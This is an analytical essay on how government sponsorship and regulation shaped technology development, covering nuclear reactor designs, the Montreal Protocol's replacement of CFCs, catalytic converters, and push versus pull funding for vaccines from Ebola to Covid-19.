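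Molten salt reactors, in which the fuel is usually dissolved in a hot liquid salt, are at a much earlier stage. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran one from 1965 to 1969, before Shaw's division withdrew its support for such work. China started an experimental one in the Gobi Desert in 2023. It produces no electricity and about 2 megawatts of heat, less than the American reactor did. Although the Oak Ridge experiment worked, the design stalled for more than fifty years after its sponsor withdrew.

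The United States has returned to several of the designs it dropped. Since 2020 the Department of Energy has agreed to share the cost of two large demonstration projects, TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming and X-energy's gas-cooled reactor in Texas. X-energy plans to supply steam and power to a chemical works, the same role as Xuwei. Neither plant produces electricity yet. Rofer warned in 2015 that the experiments of the 1960s were barely a proof of concept and that regulations had changed too much for engineers to rely on the old data, which helps explain why the revival is slow.

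*The Reactor Around the Corner* (Lewis, Sibley and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of advanced reactors promise safer operation, less waste and a lower risk that material will be diverted to weapons. Most of these promises have yet to be fulfilled. A reactor of a new size or shape is also not always a new type. Many people regard small modular reactors as advanced nuclear power, but the one Canada is building at Darlington is a boiling water reactor.

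New designs remain a small part of the industry. In 2026 the World Nuclear Association counted 438 reactors able to operate and 80 under construction. The first four plants on its list of recent grid connections that spring were pressurised water reactors. The fifth was a heavy water reactor in India, which has kept building that type for decades. India and Canada show that a country can stay with a different design if its government is willing to keep funding the work of gaining experience with it. In Arthur's terms, a large enough home market can lock in a design that differs from the one dominant elsewhere.

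### Was this a change of order?

The three rival designs all provide the same capability, making electricity from nuclear fission. By the first of the four tests, then, light water's success is mainly a change of design. It would be a case about the order of development only if light water's lead delayed some protective capability.

The best candidate for a technology that Navy sponsorship delayed is a power reactor that cools itself safely when all its pumps and power supplies fail. In 2023, engineers at Shidao Bay deliberately cut off the cooling to each reactor unit, and the heat escaped without intervention. By then, large reactors that could not do this had been in wide use for about half a century. The Navy is not responsible for all of that gap, because small reactors are easier to cool than large ones whatever their design, and some newer light water reactors can cool themselves for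 about three days.

Nobody intended this sequence, so the case fails the second test. The Navy was not comparing risks to civilians, and the Atomic Energy Commission chose Shippingport's design because it could build that design quickly. Shaw did intend to change which reactors came next, but the breeder he wanted never became a commercial product in the United States.

Other countries provide unusually good evidence for the third test. Britain, France and Canada developed different designs at the same time, which shows that light water was not the only feasible way to begin. Without the submarine programme, light water would very likely have been less ready when Eisenhower wanted a power station in 1953. The claim that some other design would dominate today is much weaker, because it assumes that American companies would have chosen that design, that it would have improved as much as light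 water did, and that France or Britain would not have abandoned their own designs anyway.

On the fourth test, the effect has lasted far longer than the pause on recombinant DNA. Pressurised water reactors became the leading type in the 1970s and have increased in number since. Part of the reason is what Thomas Hughes called technological momentum, which comes from trained staff and specialised factories. Increasing returns also helped, as they later did in making solar panels cheap. Reactors also last a long time, so a light water plant begun in 2026 could still be running in the 2090s.

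## Regulation that creates demand for a substitute: replacing CFCs

A government can also end a technology's lead by restricting it. In the 1970s chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were entrenched in refrigeration. They were cheap, manufacturers had designed refrigerators and car air conditioners around them, and buyers had no reason to pay more for another chemical. Yet by the mid-1990s rich countries had almost stopped making CFCs, because an international treaty required it.

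Economists use the term "induced innovation" for invention that responds to prices, regulation or expected demand, an idea John Hicks put forward in 1932. Historians and economists disagree about whether regulation led companies to invent substitutes for CFCs or whether companies already had them.

### A safe chemical that turned out to be dangerous

CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and two colleagues at General Motors identified them as refrigerants. They were themselves a substitute, since earlier refrigerants were poisonous or flammable and CFCs were neither. Manufacturers later sold them as aerosol propellants, as gases for making foam and as solvents for cleaning electronics.

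In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that this stability would let CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where they would break down and release chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

Governments dealt with the easiest uses first. In 1975 the consumer-goods company SC Johnson gave up CFC propellants and advertised the change. Most American companies had followed by the time federal agencies banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Canada and Sweden also adopted bans, but most of Europe did not. World CFC production dipped,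 then started rising again in the early 1980s because people were buying more refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

The aerosol ban led to little invention. Companies switched to hydrocarbon gases, pump sprays and roll-on deodorants, which were cheap and already available. Replacing the CFCs in a refrigerator was much harder.

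### The treaty and its trade rules

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on the other uses of CFCs, but industry resisted and the new Reagan administration was unsympathetic. The National Academy of Sciences also lowered its prediction of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent. Then in May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

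On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1998, and it restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. The restrictions extended to products containing CFCs, and the parties threatened to add products that were made using CFCs but did not contain them. A company therefore could not escape the limits by moving its factory abroad and exporting from there, and a country that refused to join risked losing export markets.

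In London in 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. They also agreed to control hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that still did some damage to ozone.

### Were the substitutes ready?

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. thinks the promise of substitutes helped make the treaty possible. In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, he points out that DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. The head of DuPont's CFC division said in 1988 that there was "an opportunity for a billion-pound market". Others have gone further and written that substitutes were readily available before the negotiations.

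An anonymous former lobbyist for the car repair trade took that stronger view in a message reproduced in the blog post *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011). He recalled that, before the Senate voted on the treaty, his industry knew that substitutes existed, would cost more and probably would not work quite as well. But the Senate voted in March 1988, six months after the signing, so the industry could have learned this after the treaty was signed. He also said that trade groups had estimated the cost to consumers well before the signing. That is better evidence for his view, though a cost estimate does not require a finished product.

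The legal scholar Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, says the claim that CFC substitutes were readily available is wrong. In a reply printed in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he says any competent chemist could have listed a couple of dozen plausible alternatives soon after the 1974 warning. But DuPont reported in 1979 that each had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs, and would take ten years to develop. When the threat of regulation receded in 1979 and 1980, DuPont and its competitors stopped their research within a year. According to Parson, the important technical advances began in early 1988, after governments had agreed to halve CFC production.

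Other evidence confirms that research stopped. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont withdrew its funding in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more while CFCs remained available. In September 1986, a year before the treaty, DuPont said that neither the market nor regulatory policy had provided the incentives needed to commercialise the alternatives, and that with such incentives companies could introduce them in volume in about five years. DuPont had an interest in excusing its inaction, but its explanation is consistent with its spending. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) estimates that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. The company decided to revive the programme in 1986, then committed more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, which together exceed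 the earlier total before adjusting for inflation.

A rumour that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough also circulated among its European rivals. Parson traces its first appearance in print to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at the British producer ICI. Maxwell appears to have co-written that article, but by 1997 he and Briscoe described the breakthrough only as something European producers feared.

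Pielke's dates are compatible with Parson's account, since a company can know of a molecule without having a product to sell. Pielke himself quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who described a chicken-and-egg problem in which substitutes required regulation, but many people thought regulation required the promise of substitutes.

The research of the 1970s made a later programme easier to justify, but that programme would still have been a waste of money in 1982, when hardly anyone expected new rules. Suppose a research programme costs $100 million and earns $300 million if governments restrict CFCs, but nothing if they do not. It is worthwhile only if the company thinks the chance of restrictions is above one in three. If earlier research has already cut the remaining cost to $60 million, a chance above one in five is enough.

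DuPont also had a commercial reason to support regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe describe CFCs as a low-profit business with too much manufacturing capacity. The substitutes would be harder to make, so fewer companies could compete, and DuPont expected to sell them at much higher prices. This explains why DuPont broke with the rest of the industry in 1986 to back international limits. It also supports Parson's main point, because DuPont needed governments to create the market.

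### Why a known molecule was not yet a product

Chemists knew which compounds to consider because a substitute had to behave much like a CFC. The common refrigerant CFC-12 has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does less damage to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) with no chlorine. Companies already made HCFC-22 in large quantities, but it did not suit every use. HFC-134a was a closer match for CFC-12 in refrigerators and cars.

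| Year | Progress of HFC-134a |
|---|---|
| 1976 | DuPont identifies it as a possible replacement |
| 1980 | DuPont patents a process for making it |
| About 1981 | Producers stop their research on substitutes |
| 1986 | DuPont decides to resume research |
| 1987 | Only laboratory quantities exist, and nobody has begun long-term toxicity tests |
| 1990 | ICI and DuPont open the first commercial-scale plants |

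A patented process that works in a laboratory may still be too expensive or unreliable for a factory. Companies also had to find out whether years of exposure would harm workers. Compressors needed new lubricants because HFC-134a does not mix well with the mineral oil used in CFC-12 systems. Engineers also had to check that HFC-134a would not damage seals and hoses. Much of this work depended on customers, who would not redesign their equipment for a chemical they might never be able to buy.

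The treaty gave companies a reason to do this work at the same time. Thirteen producers set up joint programmes to test the toxicity and environmental effects of the new chemicals, so that they did not each have to repeat the same studies. Car manufacturers jointly announced that they would adopt HFC-134a as soon as they could get it, before regulators had approved it. Andersen and colleagues, some of whom helped to organise the transition, write that this gave chemical companies the confidence to invest.

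Progress was faster than experts had predicted. In 1988 an international panel estimated that new compounds would take five to ten years to reach the market, and company officials told the Los Angeles Times, in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, that alternatives for key uses were at least five years away. The first HFC-134a plants opened two years later. Producers had expected HFC-134a to cost three to eight times as much as CFCs, but by 2015 it cost slightly more than twice as much after adjusting for inflation, according to Seidel, Ye and Andersen (2015), in *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol*.

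### Measuring the effect on invention

In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023), the economist Eugenie Dugoua made the first quantitative study of whether the treaty induced research on substitutes. She listed 14 molecules that experts of the time considered the best candidate substitutes, then searched the text of US patents and of articles in Elsevier's scientific journals for every name each molecule went by. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the molecules. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* published the study as Dugoua (2025).

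Patents and articles mentioning these CFC substitutes were few and roughly level before 1987, then rose steeply. Research in general might have grown for other reasons, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which companies use in similar industries but have nothing to do with ozone.

Her first method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the substitutes. Suppose patents per substitute rise from 5 a year to 30, while patents per comparison chemical rise from 5 to 9. The estimated effect is 25 minus 4, or 21 patents a year per substitute. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treaty. Dugoua made this more plausible by choosing for comparison the 28 pollutants whose trends before 1987 were closest to those of the substitutes,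 and by adjusting for the subjects the documents discussed.

In her second method, synthetic control, she treated the 14 substitutes as a single unit and compared them with a weighted mixture of pollutants. She chose the weights so that the mixture matched the substitutes as closely as possible up to 1985. The gap that opened after 1987 is the estimated effect. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, she repeated the analysis for each pollutant as if the treaty had applied to it, and few showed a gap as large.

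| Method | Additional patents a year, 1988–1992 | Additional articles a year, 1988–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 21 per molecule, a rise of about 400% | 13 per molecule, a rise of about 500% |
| Synthetic control | 84 in total, a rise of about 135% | 49 in total, a rise of about 180% |

Dugoua's headline figure for articles under the first method is 500 percent, though her detailed results give 576 percent. The two methods give different results partly because the first counts a patent once for each substitute it mentions, while the second counts each patent only once. About 40 percent of the patents mention more than one substitute. The lower figures are therefore safer to quote, and by those figures research on substitutes still more than doubled.

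### Hidden inventions and worried consumers

If companies had developed substitutes secretly before 1987, the treaty would have given them a strong reason to patent before their competitors did. Dugoua found a gradual increase in applications after the signing, rather than a burst in the first months. Of the 566 companies that patented on substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had not done so before, and these newcomers filed 43 percent of the patents.

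DuPont and its American competitor Allied filed some influential patents within weeks of the signing, which suggests that they had a head start, but most of their patents came from 1989 onwards. Similarly, the trade journal ACHR News reports in *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants* that DuPont researchers had filed 20 patents on HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989. Pielke mentions more than 20 DuPont applications "immediately before and after" the signing, but doesn't separate those filed before it from those filed after, which is the difference that matters here.

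Public alarm about the ozone hole might also have driven the research. To test this, Dugoua identified six substitutes that companies used only in ways consumers never see, such as cleaning precision parts or cooling large buildings. Patents on almost all of them also rose sharply. This makes a consumer boycott an unlikely explanation, but companies could still have been responding to scientific news rather than to the treaty. In March 1988 a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs. Anyone who read the panel's report could have expected stricter rules even without the treaty.

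The estimates also combine the effects of the 1987 signing with those of the 1990 and 1992 agreements and the national laws that implemented them. Dugoua compares these measures with a scenario in which countries did little on their own. That scenario may underestimate what the United States would have done, since DuPont officials believed in 1986 that strict domestic rules were coming unless industry acted. Her results are good evidence that regulation induced the research, but weaker evidence that an international treaty was necessary.

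### What patent counts cannot show

A patent does not show that anyone can make a product at a reasonable price, and companies may patent more minor improvements when they expect a larger market. A patent that mentions a substitute also may not help replace CFCs in products such as refrigerators. The most cited patent in Dugoua's collection covers an asthma inhaler that uses HFC-134a, which did replace a CFC propellant. But the patent's many citations may only reflect how often drug companies cite patents.

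The largest omission is the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals that ended without one of the 14 molecules as a replacement. Andersen and colleagues estimate that about 85 percent of these chemicals' former uses ended through other technologies, better containment or people doing without the product.

The electronics industry is the best example. It cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, which chemical companies expected to be the hardest CFC to replace. In 1988 AT&T and a small company called Petroferm announced a cleaner made from natural ingredients, and other companies found ways to solder that left nothing to clean. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, while chemical companies were still looking for a new molecule to replace it. Dugoua's counts probably understate how much the treaty changed in industries like this one.

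Falkner uses such cases to argue that companies do more than obey the standards governments set. The electronics companies worked quickly because solvents were a tiny part of their costs and they were used to changing their methods. Refrigerator manufacturers faced the same treaty but waited for their chemical suppliers. Companies' decisions also affected the treaty. DuPont's announcement in 1988 and the rapid progress in aerosols made it easier for governments to agree to a complete ban in 1990.

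Dugoua reaches a similar conclusion from economic theory. In Scott Barrett's 1994 model, many countries will join an environmental agreement only if complying is cheap, in which case they would have made most of the pollution cuts anyway. Barrett treats the cost of reducing pollution as fixed, but if it falls as companies gain experience, a modest but binding agreement can make a stricter one affordable a few years later. The complete ban that countries agreed to in 1990 would have been too expensive for them to accept in 1987.

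### The cost of the new order

HFCs contain no chlorine, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The transition still helped the climate because CFCs cause more warming. Per tonne, HFC-134a causes about one-eighth as much as the CFC it replaced. Andersen and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2010 the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals was preventing emissions equivalent to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, at least five times the target of the Kyoto Protocol's first period. But HFC emissions grew as demand for cooling increased.

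A less harmful refrigerant was available for at least some uses. In 1992 Greenpeace arranged for a struggling East German manufacturer to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer and cause very little warming. By 1996 this design had about 90 percent of the German household market. It did not catch on in North America, where safety rules effectively excluded flammable refrigerants and manufacturers had already chosen HFC-134a. The Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs but did not determine what would replace them, and the companies with the closest ties to refrigerator makers were selling HFCs.

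In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFCs as well. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets. Some large users have yet to start. India's freeze begins in 2028, according to Zaelke and Osho's *Climate action whose time is here* (2026). allAfrica also reported that in early November 2026 the parties were negotiating three more years of financial help for developing countries, worth as much as $1.7 billion.

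Officials at a meeting held by China's environment ministry in September 2026 said that fully implementing the amendment should avoid 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century (Legal Daily, 2026). Chemical companies have developed other refrigerants, called hydrofluoroolefins, that cause much less warming than HFCs. If the amendment works, it will end several decades of wide HFC use that began after an earlier regulation created most of the market for them.

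### The catalytic converter

In 1970 the US Congress gave car manufacturers an even more demanding deadline. New cars had to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by the 1975 model year, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides by 1976. No manufacturer had a production car that could meet these limits.

As with HFC-134a, the principle was already known. In the 1950s, the engineer Eugene Houdry had developed catalytic converters, which use a catalyst to make exhaust gases less harmful. But the lead in petrol quickly ruined the catalyst, and car buyers had little reason to pay for cleaner air that everybody would share. After 1970, companies developed durable converters, and the EPA required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. Most new American cars had converters by the 1975 model year.

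Industry said the original car standards were impossible to meet, and the cars did not meet them on time. The EPA and Congress postponed the standards several times, and Congress permanently relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides in 1977. Postponement is a risk for any rule of this kind, because a company that expects the government to give way has less reason to invest. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, began with a target that industry thought it could probably meet and was later tightened. Both the protocol and the car standards produced a technology that buyers would not have paid for voluntarily. Honda also met the 1975 limits with a redesigned engine and no converter, another case of a rule leading to a solution that regulators had not planned.

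### How far the order changed

CFCs had been in use for almost sixty years when the treaty was signed, so no substitute could have come first. On the first of the four tests, this is a late replacement, and cooling is the same capability whichever chemical provides it. The regulators changed the order in a narrower sense, in that substitutes became widely available before most people in developing countries owned a refrigerator or an air conditioner, and before CFC use could grow as DuPont and the EPA had both expected.

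The regulators intended to replace CFCs, so the case passes the second test. They did not intend to create a large market for greenhouse gases, although scientists and some car executives already worried about the warming effect of HFCs.

The early 1980s provide unusually good evidence of what would have happened without regulation. Companies knew of the substitutes and had the money to develop them, but stopped work on them when they no longer expected to be regulated. Refrigerant makers would probably not have resumed on their own, because HFC-134a still cost about twice as much as CFCs after 25 years of production, and few buyers would have chosen it voluntarily. But some replacements in aerosols and electronics turned out to be cheaper and might eventually have spread without a treaty.

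The change has lasted for more than three decades. By 2017 the parties had phased out 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals controlled by the treaty. The phase-out has needed enforcement because CFCs remain cheap to make. After 2012, scientists detected new emissions of CFC-11, much of it from eastern China. Emissions fell again only after the scientists published their findings and the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

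## Paying for one technology first: vaccines and solar power

The Montreal Protocol made companies develop substitutes by taking the old product off the market. That approach would not have worked for most vaccines, which have no harmful product to replace, or for solar power in 2000, when hardly any government was ready to ban coal. Sponsors who wanted these technologies sooner had to pay for them. Their money helped produce a Covid-19 vaccine eleven months after scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus, but four decades of funding have not produced an HIV vaccine.

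### Paying for research and paying for results

"Push" funding pays for research whether or not it succeeds, while "pull" funding is a promise to buy a product if somebody makes it.

Suppose a vaccine costs $500 million to develop and has a 20 percent chance of working. To break even on average, a company would need to earn $2.5 billion from a working vaccine, but the people who need it can pay only $500 million in total. A sponsor could promise to buy another $2 billion worth of doses if the vaccine works, which would cost the sponsor $400 million on average. Or it could give the company the same $400 million for research at the start. Either way, the company would break even on average.

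The main difference between a purchase promise and a research grant is who has to judge the science. A company working toward a promised purchase loses its own money if it backs a bad idea, so it has a reason to give up early. A grant sponsor has to work out which laboratory deserves the money, and the laboratory has little reason to admit that a project is failing.

Purchase promises work badly for products that are a long way off. If the chance of success is 2 percent instead of 20, the company needs to expect $25 billion if it succeeds, and it may doubt that any government would pay that much. Also, for a company that pays 10 percent a year to raise money, a payment twelve years away is worth less than a third of its face value today. Research grants can support work this early, but they don't guarantee that anyone will build a factory afterwards.

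### Does money change what people work on?

In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), the economist Amy Finkelstein studied three American policies that made some vaccines more profitable. In 1986 Congress set up a fund that protected manufacturers from lawsuits over several childhood vaccines. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover flu vaccination. Officials wanted more people to take existing vaccines and were not trying to encourage new ones.

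Finkelstein counted new clinical trials from 1983 to 1999 for the six diseases or groups of diseases that the policies affected, and for 26 diseases they did not. She compared the two sets using difference-in-differences, the method Dugoua later used to study CFC substitutes. Before 1987, each affected disease averaged about 0.5 new trials a year, and the policies added 1.2 to 1.3 a year. Trials had not started to increase before the policies took effect, so a scientific advance is unlikely to have prompted both the policies and the trials.

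The response was large compared with earlier research, but it cost little relative to the new revenue. The hepatitis B and flu policies raised expected sales by an average of $308 million a year. At about $16 million per trial, the extra trials cost roughly $19 million a year, or 6 cents for each additional dollar of expected sales.

Companies also responded too quickly to have invented new vaccines. Trials increased after about a year, and in the first three years nearly all the increase came from companies that already sold a vaccine. Finkelstein concluded that these companies already had workable products they had not yet pursued. She found no effect on animal testing or patents, though her data on these were poor. New approvals increased only after a policy had been in place for seven years or more.

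Her example of a large benefit has not held up well. She suggested that the Medicare policy led to the nasal flu vaccine approved in 2003, and estimated that its greater effectiveness was worth over $4 billion a year. For the estimate, she assumed that regulators would soon approve the vaccine for older people, but they approved it only for people under 50. Researchers had already been developing the weakened virus it uses since the 1960s, which fits her conclusion that a bigger market mostly helps to finish existing projects.

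More recent evidence from China supports the same conclusion. The national insurer there covers new drugs in return for steep price cuts, which lowers the profit on each sale but increases the number of sales. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found that this policy added 0.56 drug trials per disease per year.

Research grants can fund earlier-stage work, but scientists are reluctant to change subject. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), the economist Kyle Myers studied calls for proposals in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the NIH's topic,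 but both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers also estimated what it costs to attract applicants whose research is further from the topic. Scientists who would have to change their work more were less likely to apply, and larger sums only partly made up for this. By his measure of research similarity, a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change subject by 30 percent, more than any common NIH grant provides. Similarity matters so much that being among the 1 percent of scientists closest to a topic has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

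A funder in a hurry can therefore recruit only scientists who already work on similar problems. Even so, Myers (2020) found in the published version of *The Elasticity of Science* that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than cover the extra cost. But if hardly any scientists work on similar problems, the funder has to start years before it needs the answer.

### The Ebola vaccine that nobody wanted to buy

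The first successful Ebola vaccine was an unplanned result of an experiment by the virologist Heinz Feldmann, who was testing whether Ebola's outer coat made it deadly. He put part of the coat on a weakened livestock virus, vesicular stomatitis virus (VSV), and injected mice with it. National Geographic's *Why existing vaccines won't help this Ebola outbreak* reports that none of the mice fell ill and that they later survived exposure to Ebola.

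By 2003 Thomas Geisbert and his colleagues knew that one injection of an Ebola vaccine protected monkeys. Companies showed little interest. "It's not a moneymaker, nobody really wanted to pick it up," Geisbert recalls in *The Most Promising Ebola Vaccine Has Been Sitting on the Shelf*. Outbreaks were small and rare, and happened in countries that could not pay much.

In March 2014 health officials identified Ebola in Guinea, and the epidemic that followed killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. The first clinical trials of the VSV vaccine began that October. A trial to test whether it prevented the disease began in Guinea in March 2015, when the epidemic was already declining. Researchers vaccinated the contacts of each new patient either immediately or after three weeks. From the tenth day on, nobody in the group vaccinated immediately developed Ebola, while 16 people in the other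 group did.

The vaccine worked in monkeys eleven years before its first clinical trial. Trials then took about nine months to produce the first evidence that it protected people. Scientific obstacles do not explain most of the eleven-year delay. With earlier safety trials, researchers could have started vaccinating in Guinea some months sooner, perhaps before cases peaked in the autumn of 2014. Those safety trials could not have shown that the vaccine worked, because that requires testing it in people at risk of infection.

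In 2016 Gavi, an organisation that buys vaccines for poor countries, paid the manufacturer Merck $5 million in advance. In return Merck agreed to seek a licence for its Ebola vaccine and to keep 300,000 doses available in the meantime. The vaccine was already available when Ebola broke out in eastern Congo in 2018, and health workers used it widely there, more than a year before regulators licensed it as Ervebo.

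### Choosing which disease to prepare for

In December 2015, after the West African epidemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) published its first list of diseases that could cause an emergency and lacked adequate vaccines or drugs. In 2018 it added "Disease X", meaning a pathogen nobody had yet identified. Governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017 to pay for vaccines against such diseases. CEPI planned to take candidates through early human trials before an outbreak, so that only the test of effectiveness would remain. It began with Lassa fever, Nipah virus and MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus.

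Any such list leaves something out. Ervebo is licensed against only one of the several viruses that cause Ebola disease. Another of them, Bundibugyo virus, had caused two known outbreaks before 2026, and CEPI had put its money into related viruses that it judged more dangerous, according to Scientific American. That was reasonable on the evidence at the time. In 2026 Bundibugyo caused a large epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that officials had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths by 30 November.

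Geisbert had helped develop a Bundibugyo vaccine more than 15 years earlier. It had protected monkeys, even when they received it 20 to 30 minutes after exposure, according to Houston Public Media's *What will it take to get a vaccine for the Ebola strain* (2026). But nobody had tested it in people when the epidemic began, as the non-profit developer IAVI (2026) acknowledged.

Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* (2026) blames the lack of a market, not a shortage of scientific knowledge. Gavi has an interest in this explanation because it raises money to correct market failures, but the history of Geisbert's two vaccines supports the explanation. In June CEPI announced more than $60 million of push funding for three candidates, and Gavi approved up to $40 million of pull funding to help manufacturers invest in production.

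In June the WHO considered Geisbert's design the most promising, but its advisers first chose two others for the main trial. One, from the University of Oxford, uses the same technology as Oxford's Covid-19 vaccine, and its manufacturer had made about 620,000 doses by the end of November. The other is an mRNA vaccine from Moderna. According to CEPI (2026), a volunteer in Canada received the first dose on 3 August. Gavi had reported in June that little Bundibugyo-specific data existed on either technology, but that both were quick to manufacture. Investment in a general method of making vaccines can therefore help against a disease that was not on anyone's list. Here it did not help enough, because thousands of people had died before the first Bundibugyo-specific vaccine entered the trial.

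Some of this delay is unavoidable because, as the consultancy Dalberg points out, researchers cannot run effectiveness trials unless the disease is still spreading. But they could have done the animal studies and the first safety trials at any time in the previous decade.

### A guaranteed price for pneumococcal vaccine

The best-known purchase promise was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. American regulators licensed one in 2000, but it was expensive and did not cover some strains common in Africa and Asia. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment. Manufacturers that joined had to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, they received an extra $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of their doses, which helped cover the cost of new factories.

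GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer joined in 2010, and the first countries introduced the vaccines within about a year. In a 2020 review, the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that more than 150 million children had received one. Coverage in the countries Gavi supports caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than it did for rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This comparison covers only two vaccines, however, and rotavirus vaccine had supply problems of its own.

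Both companies were already close to finishing their vaccines for rich countries when the commitment began, so it cannot have caused them to invent anything. It changed how soon poor countries could use the vaccines. Médecins Sans Frontières argued that donors had overpaid two large companies for products they would have made anyway. The Serum Institute of India is a better example of a new entrant. Its vaccine won WHO approval in 2019, ten years after the commitment began, and cost about $2 a dose. But the commitment was not its only support, since the Gates Foundation also gave it research funding.

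### Operation Warp Speed

On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments to produce Covid-19 vaccines. By the end of the year it had committed about $18 billion. It supported six main candidates, two for each of three platforms (general methods of making a vaccine).

| Developer | Platform | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|
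| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | Regulators authorised it on 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | Regulators authorised it on 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | Regulators authorised it in February 2021, then restricted it because of rare blood clots |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford | Viral vector | No authorisation, though other countries used it widely |
| Novavax | Protein | Regulators authorised it in July 2022 |
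| Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline | Protein | No authorisation, after a weak response in older people delayed it |

Using several platforms guarded against the failure of any one of them. Suppose each candidate had a 30 percent chance of working in time. If the six candidates' chances were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 percent. If the two candidates on each platform always succeeded or failed together, but the three platforms were independent, it would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. If all six used the same platform and succeeded or failed together, it would be 30 percent.

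The programme also paid companies to start production before they had trial results. A company normally waits, because doses of a failed vaccine are worthless. Because the government took on that risk, companies could manufacture doses during the trials without shortening them. Production still fell short of the original aim of 300 million doses by January 2021. Companies had released about 64 million by the end of that month.

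This money cannot have paid for the design of Moderna's vaccine or the start of its first trial. Moderna and the NIH settled the design within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The trial began in March, five days after the WHO declared a pandemic, as The Dispatch notes, and two months before Operation Warp Speed began.

Earlier research made that speed possible. An mRNA vaccine gives cells the instructions for making a viral protein, so changing the target mainly means changing the sequence. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported how to alter mRNA so that it did not set off a damaging immune reaction. Other researchers developed the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells. By 2017 scientists studying MERS had worked out how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise, and both Moderna and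 Pfizer used their method. CEPI had also paid for work on a MERS vaccine at Oxford. CEPI and the NIH had chosen coronaviruses partly because SARS and MERS had shown the danger, though nobody knew that a new one would appear in 2019.

Moderna, which had never sold a product, received almost $1 billion from the US government to develop its vaccine and a further $1.5 billion order for 100 million doses. Pfizer took no American research money, though its partner BioNTech received €375 million from the German government. Pfizer accepted a $1.95 billion US order for its first 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine, which they did a week before authorising Moderna's. A purchase promise was enough for a company as rich as Pfizer, which might have gone ahead without one. Without development funding, Moderna would have struggled to pay for a trial of 30,000 people and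 a network of factories.

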